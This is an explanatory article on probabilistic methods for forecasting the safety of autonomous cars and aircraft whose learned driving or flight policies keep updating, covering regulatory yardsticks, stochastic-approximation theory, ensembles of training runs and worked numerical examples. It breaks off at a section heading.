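# Stochastic models for forecasting the behaviour of autonomous vehicles that keep learning

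## What it means to forecast the behaviour of a vehicle that keeps learning

An autonomous vehicle is an aircraft or road vehicle that senses its surroundings and controls its own motion without continuous human direction. Much of the software in these vehicles is trained on data rather than built from hand-written rules, and in some designs the training continues or resumes after the vehicle enters service. A stochastic model is a mathematical model that assigns probabilities to the possible values of something that changes partly by chance. Researchers use such models to estimate what a vehicle with changing software may do next month or next year, and how likely dangerous outcomes are.

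Forecasting is needed because a test gives evidence only about the software that ran in it. In a self-driving car or a pilotless aircraft, the critical part of that software is the *policy*, the rule that turns what the vehicle senses into what it does. A driving policy might take in camera images and speed and put out a steering angle and a brake pressure. The policy is often a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the numerical weights that are set in training. A large network has millions of them. A *policy update* is any change to those parameters after the vehicle has entered service. After an update, the vehicle runs a policy that the original tests did not cover.

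Even a small update meant to improve the vehicle often invalidates its old test results. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), warns that updates aimed at better performance often substantially degrade safety on tasks the system had met before. The same weights serve many situations, so a change that improves braking on snow can also alter braking on a dry road. Good results on the new task therefore don't show that the vehicle is still safe on the old ones, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, does not accept successful adaptation as evidence that an update preserved safety.

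An update to the policy can also cause problems outside it. Many vehicles carry a *runtime monitor*, a simpler, checked component that watches the vehicle and takes over before it passes a safety limit. Engineers may have set the monitor's thresholds by observing the old policy, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, lists the monitor's calibration among the things an update can invalidate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that certification based only on a snapshot taken before deployment is poorly suited to such machines. Forecasting is an attempt to cover the versions that come after that snapshot.

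### How fast the policy changes

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes *learned systems* from *learning systems*. A developer trains a learned system and then freezes it, so that engineers can assess each new version before anyone uses it. A learning system keeps changing its own policy while in operation. Nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, because new versions arise in the air or on the road, and the FAA for now treats such systems as a research topic.

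People say that a vehicle "learns" about changes on very different timescales, and a forecast for one is of little use for another.

*Adaptive gains* change within a single flight. A gain is a multiplier that sets how hard a controller corrects a given error. If ice or damage makes an aircraft respond sluggishly to its control surfaces, an adaptive controller can raise its gains within seconds. This is the easiest case to analyse because only a few numbers change and the structure of the controller stays fixed. But *Physical AI* describes preserving stability while learned gains change as a particular challenge.

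A *policy that learns in operation* changes over minutes, weeks or months, and many more of its parameters can change. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a small working example, a cart that balances a hinged pole by moving back and forth. A cheap onboard computer ran the policy while a remote workstation periodically sent it new parameters. The policy relied heavily on a built-in safe behaviour at first, then relied on it less and performed better as training went on. A cart and pole is not a vehicle, but the trial shows the difficulty on a small scale, because a tester who examined the cart early in training would have seen a policy that relied much more on the safe behaviour than the later policy did.

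*Releases* are the slow case, and the usual one for commercial fleets. A release is a new frozen version that the developer trains off the vehicle and then installs on the whole fleet. Each release is a learned system, and the FAA expects each one to go through safety assurance, which limits how often a developer can issue them. Over a year, though, the fleet's behaviour changes much like that of a learning system. A crash record that spans five releases mixes data from five policies and has no data on the sixth.

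### A forecast in two layers

A *behaviour forecast* is a probability distribution over what the vehicle may do at or over a stated future time or period. Its *horizon* is the length of time, or the number of policy updates, over which the forecast is meant to hold. The forecast has to combine uncertainty about which policy the vehicle will be running with uncertainty about what will happen when that policy runs.

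Take the policy first. Write $\theta_n$ for the parameters after $n$ updates. The next parameters depend on the current ones, on the data $D_n$ that the vehicle gathers between updates, and on randomness $\xi_n$ inside the training procedure, such as the order in which it draws its examples:

$$\theta_{n+1} = U(\theta_n, D_n, \xi_n)$$

The data are random because weather and traffic are random. They also depend on $\theta_n$, because the policy determines where the vehicle goes and what it encounters there. A car whose policy avoids left turns collects few examples of them. The sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ is therefore a random process with feedback, and two identical vehicles that learn separately will have different parameters by the end of the year. We write $\mu_n$ for the distribution of $\theta_n$ given what is known today.

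Now hold the parameters fixed. A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states $s_t$ (positions, speeds, the traffic nearby) and actions $a_t$. If the policy can sense the whole state, the probability of a trajectory is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_0)\,\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p(s_0)$ is the chance of starting in a given situation, $\pi_\theta$ is the chance that the policy picks a given action there, and the last factor is the chance that the world responds in a given way. The first and last factors belong to the environment and reflect the *operational design domain* (the declared roads, airspace, weather and traffic in which the vehicle is meant to work) and the *operational profile* (how often it meets each kind of condition there). An ordinary test campaign on a frozen vehicle samples from $P(\tau \mid \theta)$ for one value of $\theta$.

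The forecast averages over the policies the vehicle may have by then:

$$F_n(\tau) = \int P(\tau \mid \theta)\,\mu_n(d\theta)$$

One could forecast the vehicle's behaviour by simulating many possible learning histories, running the final policy from each through many journeys, and pooling the results. This takes a lot of computation, and the forecast can only be as accurate as the models of learning and of the environment.

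An invented example shows why the outer layer can't be skipped. Suppose a year of learning has a 99% chance of producing a policy that fails once in 100 million hours and a 1% chance of producing one that fails once in 10,000 hours. The average failure rate is about one in a million hours, a hundred times worse than the typical policy, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely, worse policy. Testing today's version, or even the most probable future version, would miss almost all the risk. It also matters whether vehicles learn separately or together. If each of 1,000 vehicles learns on its own, about ten will end up with the worse policy. If they share their parameters, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but I doubt any regulator would regard the two fleets as equivalent.

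### Chance, ignorance and harm

Some of the spread in a forecast comes from gusts, sensor noise and the movements of other drivers, which vary from one journey to the next however well anyone understands them. The rest comes from not knowing the right model. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the standard terms *aleatoric* uncertainty for the kind that comes from noise and *epistemic* uncertainty for the kind that comes from lack of information.

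The distinction matters in practice because more data reduce ignorance but not chance. An engineer who has watched 100,000 drone landings in measured winds, 1,000 of them bad, can put the rate of bad landings at one in a hundred with confidence. One bad landing in 100 gives the same estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Both estimates are less reliable for a vehicle that keeps learning, because they come from landings under last month's policy, which may have changed since. The environment can also change. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a model was fitted on and those it is used in. The National Academies observe that traditional learning theory, which assumes one unchanging distribution, breaks down under such a shift.

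A forecaster can average over the plausible models to get a single number, or calculate the forecast under each one and report the lowest and highest. The single number is easier to use, but a reader cannot tell from it whether a probability of one in a million reflects a well-understood hazard or a small suspicion that the whole model is wrong.

A range of behaviours is also different from a probability of harm. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (2020), studied only the range, for a large military helicopter choosing its own landing spot on unprepared ground. They broke down the checks that navy pilots make (size and slope of the site, wind, elevation, escape route, engine power) and turned them into a "clearance envelope". The controller may pick any spot inside the envelope, and nobody can predict which, but it must revert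 to predetermined behaviour at the edge. They examined the specification with a theorem prover, and four senior naval officers agreed that the resulting protocol was adequate, provided its assumptions held.

Such an envelope restricts what the aircraft may do but does not give the probability of an accident. For a helicopter, a narrow range of possible positions that includes a power line can be more dangerous than a wide range of landing spots in an empty field. To forecast harm, a forecaster has to identify the trajectories that count as failures, add up their probability under $F_n$, and divide by distance or time. The result is a forecast *failure rate*, the probability of an accident or other defined failure per mile driven or hour flown.

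The National Academies define risk as harm multiplied by probability, so when risk is summed over scenarios, a frequent scrape can count as much as a rare fatal crash. Airliner rules avoid this by sorting failures by severity and setting a separate maximum probability for each class.

### The two yardsticks

The airliner ceilings appear in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on showing that an airliner's systems meet the safety rules. Its unit of analysis is the *failure condition*, a dangerous state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors.

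| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

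The billion-hour figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left one per 10 million hours for all systems-related catastrophes together. Checking that total one hazard at a time proved impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours.

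The figure therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA states that it is not a goal for the accident rate. Meeting it is also not enough, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and a calculated probability counts for little if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The numbers apply to hazards that are "statistically controllable", such as worn or broken parts. For design mistakes, the FAA relies on development assurance, which sets how rigorous the engineering process must be but does not set a probability. A wrong output from a neural network looks more like a design mistake than a broken part, so applying the billion-hour figure to learned policies is questionable, though common. The National Academies compare an error rate of one in a billion with the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier, and judge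 that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The gap is real, but the classifier's accuracy is measured per image and the one-in-a-billion rate is normally per hour, and a well-designed vehicle does not crash every time it misreads one image.

A further difficulty arises only with vehicles that change, because an average can hide a rising failure rate. The FAA's average divides the failures predicted over the entire operating life of every aircraft of the type by their total hours, which is a reasonable summary for a fixed design. But a system that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate for the first half of its flying hours and at 1.9 times that rate for the second half averages exactly the permitted rate, even though its failure rate has risen nineteenfold. For a learning system, one would want to limit the failure rate at every point up to the forecast horizon as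 well as on average.

Autonomous cars are usually judged against the record of human drivers. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, puts the number of deaths at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, which is one death in about 91 million miles. The rate for the first half of 2026 was lower, at 1.02, according to NHTSA's November 2026 release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

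The annual death rate was 1.08 in 2014, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and has since fallen most of the way back, so a claim that a car will be safer than human drivers in three years also requires a forecast of the human rate. The rate also varies by state, with 2025 estimates ranging from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A driverless fleet that works in a few cities has an operational profile quite unlike the national one, so a fair comparison has to use human driving on similar roads. Deaths are the most severe outcome, but analysts can also compare injuries or crashes per mile, which accumulate much faster.

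The road and air figures are closer than they look. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour, the 2025 road rate is roughly one death per 3 million hours of driving. That is about 300 times the ceiling for one catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, but only about three times the original allowance for all such conditions combined. The comparison is still loose, because the road rate measures road deaths from every cause, while the air limits apply to dangerous failures of aircraft systems.

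### The aim as aviation stated it in 2014

The goal of forecasting a changing vehicle over its whole life predates the current generation of learned policies. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) defined two properties that people still confuse. An *adaptive* system modifies its behaviour in response to its environment and learns from experience, so its response to a given input changes over time and, "presumably, improves". A *nondeterministic* system may respond differently to identical inputs even if it never learns anything. In the two-layer picture, the distribution over trajectories represents nondeterminism, and changes in the parameters represent adaptation.

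The committee thought all the other questions were connected to that of how to assure that advanced systems, especially adaptive and nondeterministic ones, would make the airspace safer. It proposed eight research projects and marked four as the most urgent and difficult. One of those four was to develop methods to "characterize and bound" the behaviour of such systems over their complete life cycle, which means describing the range of things a system may do and setting limits on it.

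The National Research Council judged that two of the tools then in use would not be enough. One was the linearised model with normally distributed uncertainty. It replaces a curved relationship with a straight line, so that a gust twice as strong produces twice the deviation, and it assumes that deviations follow the bell curve. This often works well near the average, but accidents happen far from the average, where the estimated probability depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution. Under a normal distribution, a deviation of more than six standard deviations in one direction has a probability of about one in a billion. Under a common heavier-tailed alternative (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), scaled to the same standard deviation, the probability is about one in a thousand. A few hundred measurements might not be enough to tell the two distributions apart, yet the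 choice between them changes the estimate by a factor of a million. Learning causes further departures from the bell curve, because a population of mostly good policies and a few very bad ones has a distribution with two peaks.

The other tool was input-output testing, in which engineers feed a system a large set of scripted inputs and judge each response. The number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of conditions that can vary. Thirty yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion combinations. The committee expected neither faster computers nor cleverer experimental design to keep up with that growth. For a learning system, testing has to start again after every update.

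In place of these, the committee wanted new mathematical models of how humans and machines adapt and learn, and performance criteria that designers and testers could share, such as stability margins and resilience to unforeseen events. It also wanted a study of how pilots and controllers limit what automated systems do, because a vehicle without them needs something else to set those limits. Much of this remains to be done. At the end of 2024, the National Academies called the evaluation of whole machine-learning systems in the settings where they are used "largely a green field", and in October 2026 *Towards Safe World Models* still found little direct evidence on automatic re-certification of systems that update continuously.

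## Theory: the learning process as a random process

The models of learning that the National Research Council asked for in 2014 must supply a behaviour forecast with $\mu_n$, the distribution over the parameters a vehicle may have after $n$ updates. Researchers can treat learning as a long series of small random steps, as jumps between policy versions, or as a gradual narrowing of uncertainty about the vehicle's surroundings. They can also repeat the training many times and examine the results.

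### Learning as small random steps

*Stochastic approximation* is the theory of procedures that approach a target through many small steps, each based on noisy data. Its basic equation is a special case of the update rule $U$:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + a\,\big(h(\theta_n) + e_n\big)$$

The *drift* $h(\theta)$ is the average direction in which the data move the parameters, $e_n$ is noise with an average of zero, and the step size $a$ sets how far one update can move the policy. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, has this form. A designer who wants the parameters to settle can shrink the step over time. A vehicle that must keep adapting to new roads or worn brakes needs a step that stays above some minimum, so its parameters never stop moving.

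Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, worked out where such parameters end up. If the average update brings any two starting points closer together, the distribution of the parameters converges at a geometric rate to a single long-run distribution. For small steps this is close to a normal distribution around the target $\theta^*$, the point where the drift is zero, with covariance $aV$. The matrix $V$ solves

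$$HV + VH^{\top} + \Gamma = 0$$

where $H$ is the matrix of slopes of the drift at the target and $\Gamma$ is the covariance of the noise. At this spread, the pull towards the target exactly offsets the noise that each update adds. A forecaster therefore needs the drift, the noise covariance and the step size, and gets back a cloud of likely parameters whose width grows with the square root of the step.

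### A car that learns its following gap

An invented example with a single parameter shows what such a forecast looks like. A car learns the time gap $g$, in seconds, that it keeps behind the vehicle in front. After each trip it moves $g$ slightly towards a noisy reading of the gap that suits the local traffic:

$$g(t+1) = g(t) + a\,\big(m + e - g(t)\big)$$

The gap starts at 2.0 s, the target $m$ is 1.6 s, the step $a$ is 0.05, and the noise $e$ is normally distributed and independent from trip to trip, with a standard deviation of 0.4 s. The average gap moves halfway to the target in about 14 updates and is within 0.003 s of it after 100.

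The gap then fluctuates around 1.6 s. Each update multiplies the existing deviation by $1-a$ and adds $a$ times the noise, so the long-run variance $v$ satisfies $v = (1-a)^2 v + a^2 \times 0.16$, which gives

$$v = \frac{a \times 0.16}{2-a} \approx 0.0041$$

The standard deviation is about 0.064 s, and the gap lies between 1.47 and 1.73 s about 95% of the time. If a gap under 1.4 s counts as unsafe, the limit is 3.1 standard deviations below the target, and the chance of an unsafe gap at a given update is about 0.0009. This chance is very sensitive to the step size. A step of 0.1 would let the car adapt twice as fast but would raise the chance to about 0.015.

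The probability of 0.0009 applies to a single update, and the risk over a whole deployment is much higher. Over 1,000 updates after the gap has settled, the expected number of updates spent below the limit is about 0.9. These come in runs averaging 2.5 updates, because each gap is close to the one before, so the expected number of separate entries below the limit is about 0.36. The chance of at least one entry can't exceed the expected number of entries, so it is at most 36%. The true figure is somewhat lower, perhaps around one in three, because one entry makes another soon afterwards more likely.

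This probability also holds only if the target stays fixed. If the car moves to a city with denser traffic and the target falls to 1.5 s, the limit is only 1.6 standard deviations away. The chance of being below it at a given update then rises to about 0.06, some 65 times the original figure, even though the learning rule, the step and the noise have not changed. Forecasting this requires a model of how traffic will change, which the theory of learning does not provide.

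Whether the noise terms are independent matters nearly as much. Wang and colleagues allow noise that is correlated from one update to the next, as when a week of roadworks affects several trips in a row. An engineer who measured only the size of the noise would miss this correlation. If successive noise terms in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap would grow to about 0.107 s and the chance of being under the limit would be about 0.03.

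### The diffusion limit and the tails

When the steps are small and numerous, the sequence of updates looks like a continuous random path, and the recursion turns into a stochastic differential equation:

$$d\theta = h(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{a\,\Gamma(\theta)}\;dW$$

Here $W$ is Brownian motion, the mathematical model of continuous jitter, and one unit of the time $t$ corresponds to $1/a$ updates. The inputs are as before, except that the noise covariance may now vary with the parameters. The forecaster can use standard tools for such equations to calculate probabilities for whole paths, such as the chance that a parameter crosses a limit before a given date.

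For the time-gap car, the diffusion gives a long-run standard deviation of 0.0632 s, while the exact value is 0.0641 s. Because the tail probability is sensitive to the standard deviation, this error of about 1% lowers the estimated chance of an unsafe gap by about an eighth, from 0.0009 to 0.0008.

The classical result for this approximation also holds only over a finite time interval (*On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, 2022). At a step of 0.05, ten time units is only 200 updates. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) notes that the approximation can fail when the step is large or when the drift and noise break certain conditions. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) compared the usual diffusion with training runs on a simplified network and found that the fit got worse as the step grew. A different equation,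 derived for networks with very many parameters, tracked the runs more closely at large steps.

Wang and colleagues do bound the error in a tail probability. For a deviation of size $d$ from the target, once the effect of the starting point has died away, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{a^{3/4}\sqrt{\log(1/a)}}{d}$$

With $a = 0.05$, $d = 0.2$ s and a constant of one, the bound is about 0.9, a thousand times the probability that the forecaster wants to know. The real constant depends on the problem and could be smaller. But as $d$ grows, the bound shrinks only in proportion to $1/d$, far more slowly than a normal tail, so it is least useful for the rarest events. The bound is mathematically sound, but at realistic step sizes it cannot certify a probability near one in a billion.

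The true tail may be heavier than a normal curve's, in which case a normal curve would understate the probability of large deviations. In the time-gap example, the noise is added to the gap. In real training, part of the noise multiplies the parameters, because a random batch of data changes the strength of the pull as well as its direction. An unlucky series of batches can then multiply a deviation several times over. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) identified this multiplication as the main source of heavy tails when stochastic gradient descent fits a linear regression, and *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) notes that theorists often assume for convenience that it is absent.

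### Markov chains over policy versions

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. To use it for forecasting, an engineer can sort policies into a few classes, such as "acceptable" and "degraded", and estimate the probability that an update moves the vehicle from one class to another. If the row vector $p_n$ holds the probability of each class after $n$ updates and the matrix $P$ holds the transition probabilities, then

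$$p_{n+1} = p_n P$$

The chain gives the probability of each class at any horizon and the probability that the vehicle has entered a bad class by then. Suppose each update turns an acceptable policy into a degraded one with probability 0.001, and each later update repairs it with probability 0.05. In the long run, the vehicle spends about 2% of its time degraded, and the chance of at least one degraded period in the first 100 updates is about 10%.

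The arithmetic is easy, but the transition probabilities are hard to estimate. A developer who has watched 100 updates without a degradation still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate as high as 3% per update. At that rate, the vehicle would be degraded more than a third of the time. The present state also has to include everything that affects the next update, such as stored data from last winter if the vehicle retrains on them.

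In *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, Zhang and Xie (2026) treat the exact parameters, together with the current state of the data stream, as the state of the chain, so they don't need to sort policies into classes. They apply this approach to Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation. In their illustration, the estimates were still fluctuating after 300,000 updates and were not centred on the correct values.

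The size of the bias depends on whether the best action is unique. If it is, the bias shrinks in proportion to the step size. If two actions tie for best, the bias can shrink only with the square root of the step size, so a step 100 times smaller may reduce it only tenfold. This happens because Q-learning takes the higher of two noisy estimates and so tends to pick whichever one the noise has raised. Ties are common in driving, where passing an obstacle on the left is often as good as passing it on the right. Zhang and Xie offer a correction that works with or without ties, but it improves the estimate of the target and does not stop the fluctuation.

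### Posteriors over unknown dynamics

A vehicle may instead learn about its surroundings, for example how wind pushes it off course, and adjust its control to match. A Bayesian model starts from a *prior*, a distribution over what the unknown effect might be, and data turn the prior into a *posterior*. In a *Gaussian process*, the prior is a distribution over whole functions, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how closely the effects at two states $x$ and $x'$ should agree. After the vehicle has collected measurements $y$ with noise variance $s^2$, the posterior mean and variance at a state $x$ are

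$$m(x) = k_x^{\top}(K+s^2I)^{-1}y, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}(K+s^2I)^{-1}k_x$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between the measured states and $k_x$ those between $x$ and each of them. The inputs are the kernel, the noise level and the data, and the output is a range for the unknown effect at every state, narrow where the vehicle has been often and wide where it has not.

The variance formula does not contain the measurements $y$, which is convenient for forecasting. If a drone's designer assumes a wind effect with a standard deviation of 1 m/s and sensor noise of 0.5 m/s, they can calculate before take-off that ten readings in one place will reduce the uncertainty there to 0.16 m/s. But the formula would give the same result if the ten readings varied widely, so a badly chosen kernel can produce a narrow range around a wrong value with no sign of the error.

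The posterior directly describes only the surroundings, not the future policy. When the controller is a fixed function of the posterior, however, a forecaster can use the posterior to forecast the policy. The forecaster draws a wind field from the posterior, simulates the flights and measurements, updates the posterior, and records the resulting controller. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of $\mu_n$.

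In *Dual-quaternion learning control for autonomous vehicle trajectory tracking with safety guarantees*, Yago Nieto, Anahory Simoes and colleagues (2026) built a controller that uses a Gaussian process to learn unknown disturbances during operation and compensates for them. They proved that, with a certain probability, the error in position and orientation eventually stays within a bound, provided the Gaussian process's uncertainty is bounded. In simulation, the controller coped with a magnetic disturbance that corrupts the compass and pushes an aircraft off its altitude. The result bounds the vehicle's motion while it learns, which is more useful for safety than a distribution over parameters, but the proof's reliability depends on how well the assumed kernel fits the disturbances.

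Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues write in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that useful bounds on performance, convergence and error are hard to establish for techniques including Bayesian estimators and Markov chains. They prefer to set limits on the vehicle's behaviour in advance and have a runtime monitor enforce them.

### Ensembles of repeated learning runs

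The most direct method is to simulate $K$ learning histories, varying the random seed (the number that starts a computer's random-number generator) and the simulated experience, and to treat the resulting policies as a sample:

$$\hat\mu_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_{\theta_n^{(k)}}$$

The symbol $\delta$ puts a weight of $1/K$ on each final policy. This approach needs the real training procedure and a source of realistic data, but it doesn't need a formula for the drift or an assumption that anything is normally distributed.

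Early work on driving networks found that performance varied widely between training runs. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained the same network 12 times in simulation and found that the random seed alone could change the success rate in dense traffic by up to 42%. Starting from a network pre-trained on photographs cut the variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) used this kind of pre-trained network and trained it with five seeds on identical data. The best run had double the success rate of the worst.

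*CLOVER* (2026), by contrast, trained a driving planner with three seeds, and the final scores on the NAVSIM benchmark differed by less than 0.02 points. However, NAVSIM scores a few seconds of planned motion in recorded scenes, and the spread may appear only when the planner's actions determine the situations it faces next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence of Expert*, found this pattern on nuPlan, a benchmark that can test planners both against recorded driving and in control of a simulated car. Planners trained with different seeds matched recorded human driving almost equally well, but they differed substantially when they controlled the simulated car, and they failed in different situations. A small steering error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the planner makes a larger error, so two networks that are equally accurate on recorded data can end up driving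 differently.

Three runs are also too few to show that a spread is small. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained safe-reinforcement-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. Averaged over tasks, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three scores happened to be similar and the next 17 differed from them.

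Comparing two versions takes even more runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning outside driving, measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. With that much spread, a developer needs about 99 runs of each version to confirm an improvement of 2 points. The paper also warns against estimating the spread from successive checkpoints of a single run, which may tempt developers who have only one vehicle to observe.

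Rare bad outcomes are the hardest to detect. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the 95% interval for a new run's chance of success is 92.9% to 100% even when all 50 runs succeed. If 1% of learning histories lead to a dangerous policy, 50 runs will miss it about 60% of the time, and a forecaster needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is now practical for small simulated robots. One of the CRAX tasks took 13 minutes per run on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so 300 runs would take under three days. A driving network that learns from camera images takes far more computing time to train, and the ensemble can only include experiences that its simulator produces.

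### Why deep networks strain these models

The time-gap car has one parameter, a single target, and data that do not depend on what it has learned. Deep networks meet none of these conditions.

For a network with a million parameters, the covariance matrix $V$ has a trillion entries. That is too many to estimate from a vehicle's experience, so forecasters have to simplify, for instance by tracking a few measured behaviours, such as braking distance, instead of the weights. The theory also applies less well to such networks, because many combinations of weights produce nearly the same behaviour, and the pull in the directions between them is close to zero. When Wang and colleagues relaxed their assumption of a firm pull towards one target, the spread no longer scaled with the square root of the step size, and the limiting distribution was no longer normal.

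Training a network can also lead to many different solutions. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on the same data in the same order, after changing one copy very slightly. Changing a single weight early in training was enough for the two to reach different solutions, meaning that networks with weights part-way between theirs performed worse than either. The resulting policies form separate clusters.

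This may be less of a problem for vehicles, because a vehicle enters service with a network that has already had long training, and Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. Small updates in service will often stay within one cluster, where a normal approximation may work. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and further pre-training reduced it for some language models. A developer would have to measure stability for the vehicle's own network, or confine updates to a region certified in advance.

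The feedback from behaviour to data is harder to dismiss, because it is built into learning on the job. Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022), in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, extended the theory to data that respond to the current parameters. For the running average of the parameters after $t$ updates, with steps that shrink over time, they found a normal distribution whose covariance is approximately

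$$\frac{1}{t}\,W^{-1}\Sigma W^{-\top}, \qquad W = W_{\text{static}} + W_{\text{feedback}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise, $W_{\text{static}}$ is the ordinary pull towards the target, and $W_{\text{feedback}}$ describes how the data shift when the parameters do. Feedback that counteracts the pull makes $W$ smaller and the spread larger. If the data respond too strongly relative to the pull, there may be no equilibrium.

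In the time-gap example, other drivers' reactions to the car can make unsafe gaps much more likely. Suppose that when the car closes up, the drivers around it do too, so that the average gap it observes falls by 0.05 s for every 0.1 s it takes off its own. The effective pull halves, the standard deviation rises from 0.064 to 0.090 s, and the chance of an unsafe gap at a given update rises from 0.0009 to about 0.013. If the average fell by 0.09 s for every 0.1 s, the chance would be about 0.16. If the other drivers matched the car exactly, nothing would pull the gap back and it would wander without limit. An engineer could not discover this effect from recorded traffic, because the drivers in a recording cannot react to the car.

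The theory does not yet cover a vehicle that keeps learning, which updates its parameters with a fixed step and whose policy affects the data it learns from. Cutler and colleagues handle this feedback, but they describe an average of the parameters under shrinking steps, while a vehicle drives on its latest parameters. Wang and colleagues describe the latest parameters under a fixed step, but they assume that the noise in the data does not depend on the policy.

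*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the deployed policy changes the environment that supplies its later data. The learner may choose at random among several policies, and such a mixture can be stable in two senses. It is locally stable if no change appears worthwhile when each situation is weighted by how often the current policies encounter it. It is globally stable if no alternative policy would do better, even one that leads to quite different situations. A learner can always approach local stability, however the environment responds, but global stability requires a limit on how much the environment can change.

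The difference matters in practice for the car that avoids left turns. Because it rarely makes them, its poor handling of them barely affects its record, and its learning can look settled. If a road closure then forces it to turn left, the stable record of the previous months is little help in predicting what it will do.

### Predicted spread against actual runs

Few studies have checked a predicted spread of learning outcomes against a large number of actual runs. In the clearest example, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained small image classifiers 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the random seed. He hypothesized that each network's errors on different images are independent, like separate tosses of biased coins, so that the spread in accuracy can be calculated from the average error rate on each image.

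| Training length | Predicted standard deviation of accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 64 passes through the data | 0.145% | 0.149% |
| 4 passes through the data | 0.22% | 0.56% |

The prediction was very good for full training but wrong by a factor of 2.5 for short training, when the networks differed in real quality and tended to get many images right or wrong together. Jordan took the error rate for each image from the same runs, so the prediction was not strictly a forecast. He also derived a simpler formula for two-way classification that needs only the overall error rate and the size of the test set. Across 511 tasks, it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the measured spread.

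His results under distribution shift matter more for vehicles. He trained 1,000 larger networks on photographs and estimated how much their underlying accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.034% on new photographs of the same kind and 0.257% on sketches of the same objects, more than seven times as large. Jordan had no explanation for the difference. Testing an ensemble only inside the operational design domain could therefore make a learning process look more predictable than it will be when conditions change.

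Jordan's image classifiers all learned from a fixed dataset, so their behaviour did not affect the data they learned from. Cutler and colleagues plotted 400 runs that did include this feedback against their predicted distribution, but in an artificial problem with two parameters. No comparable study seems to exist for a car or aircraft that learns in operation, so it is not known how well any of these models predicts the spread of policies in a real fleet.

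## Theory: proved limits on updates and on the vehicle's motion

A developer who cannot predict what a vehicle will learn may still be able to limit it. Let $A$ be the set of dangerous trajectories and $\Theta$ the set of parameters that learning can reach. The chance of a dangerous trajectory after $n$ updates can't exceed its chance under the worst policy in that set:

$$F_n(A) = \int P(A \mid \theta)\,\mu_n(d\theta) \;\le\; \sup_{\theta \in \Theta} P(A \mid \theta)$$

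The right-hand side does not contain $\mu_n$, so this kind of limit does not require a random-process model of learning. Researchers have looked for such limits by confining the parameters to a safe region, by restricting or compensating for each update, and by overriding the policy when the vehicle nears danger. Each proof depends on assumptions that determine how useful it is for a real vehicle.

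### Confining the parameters to a certified region

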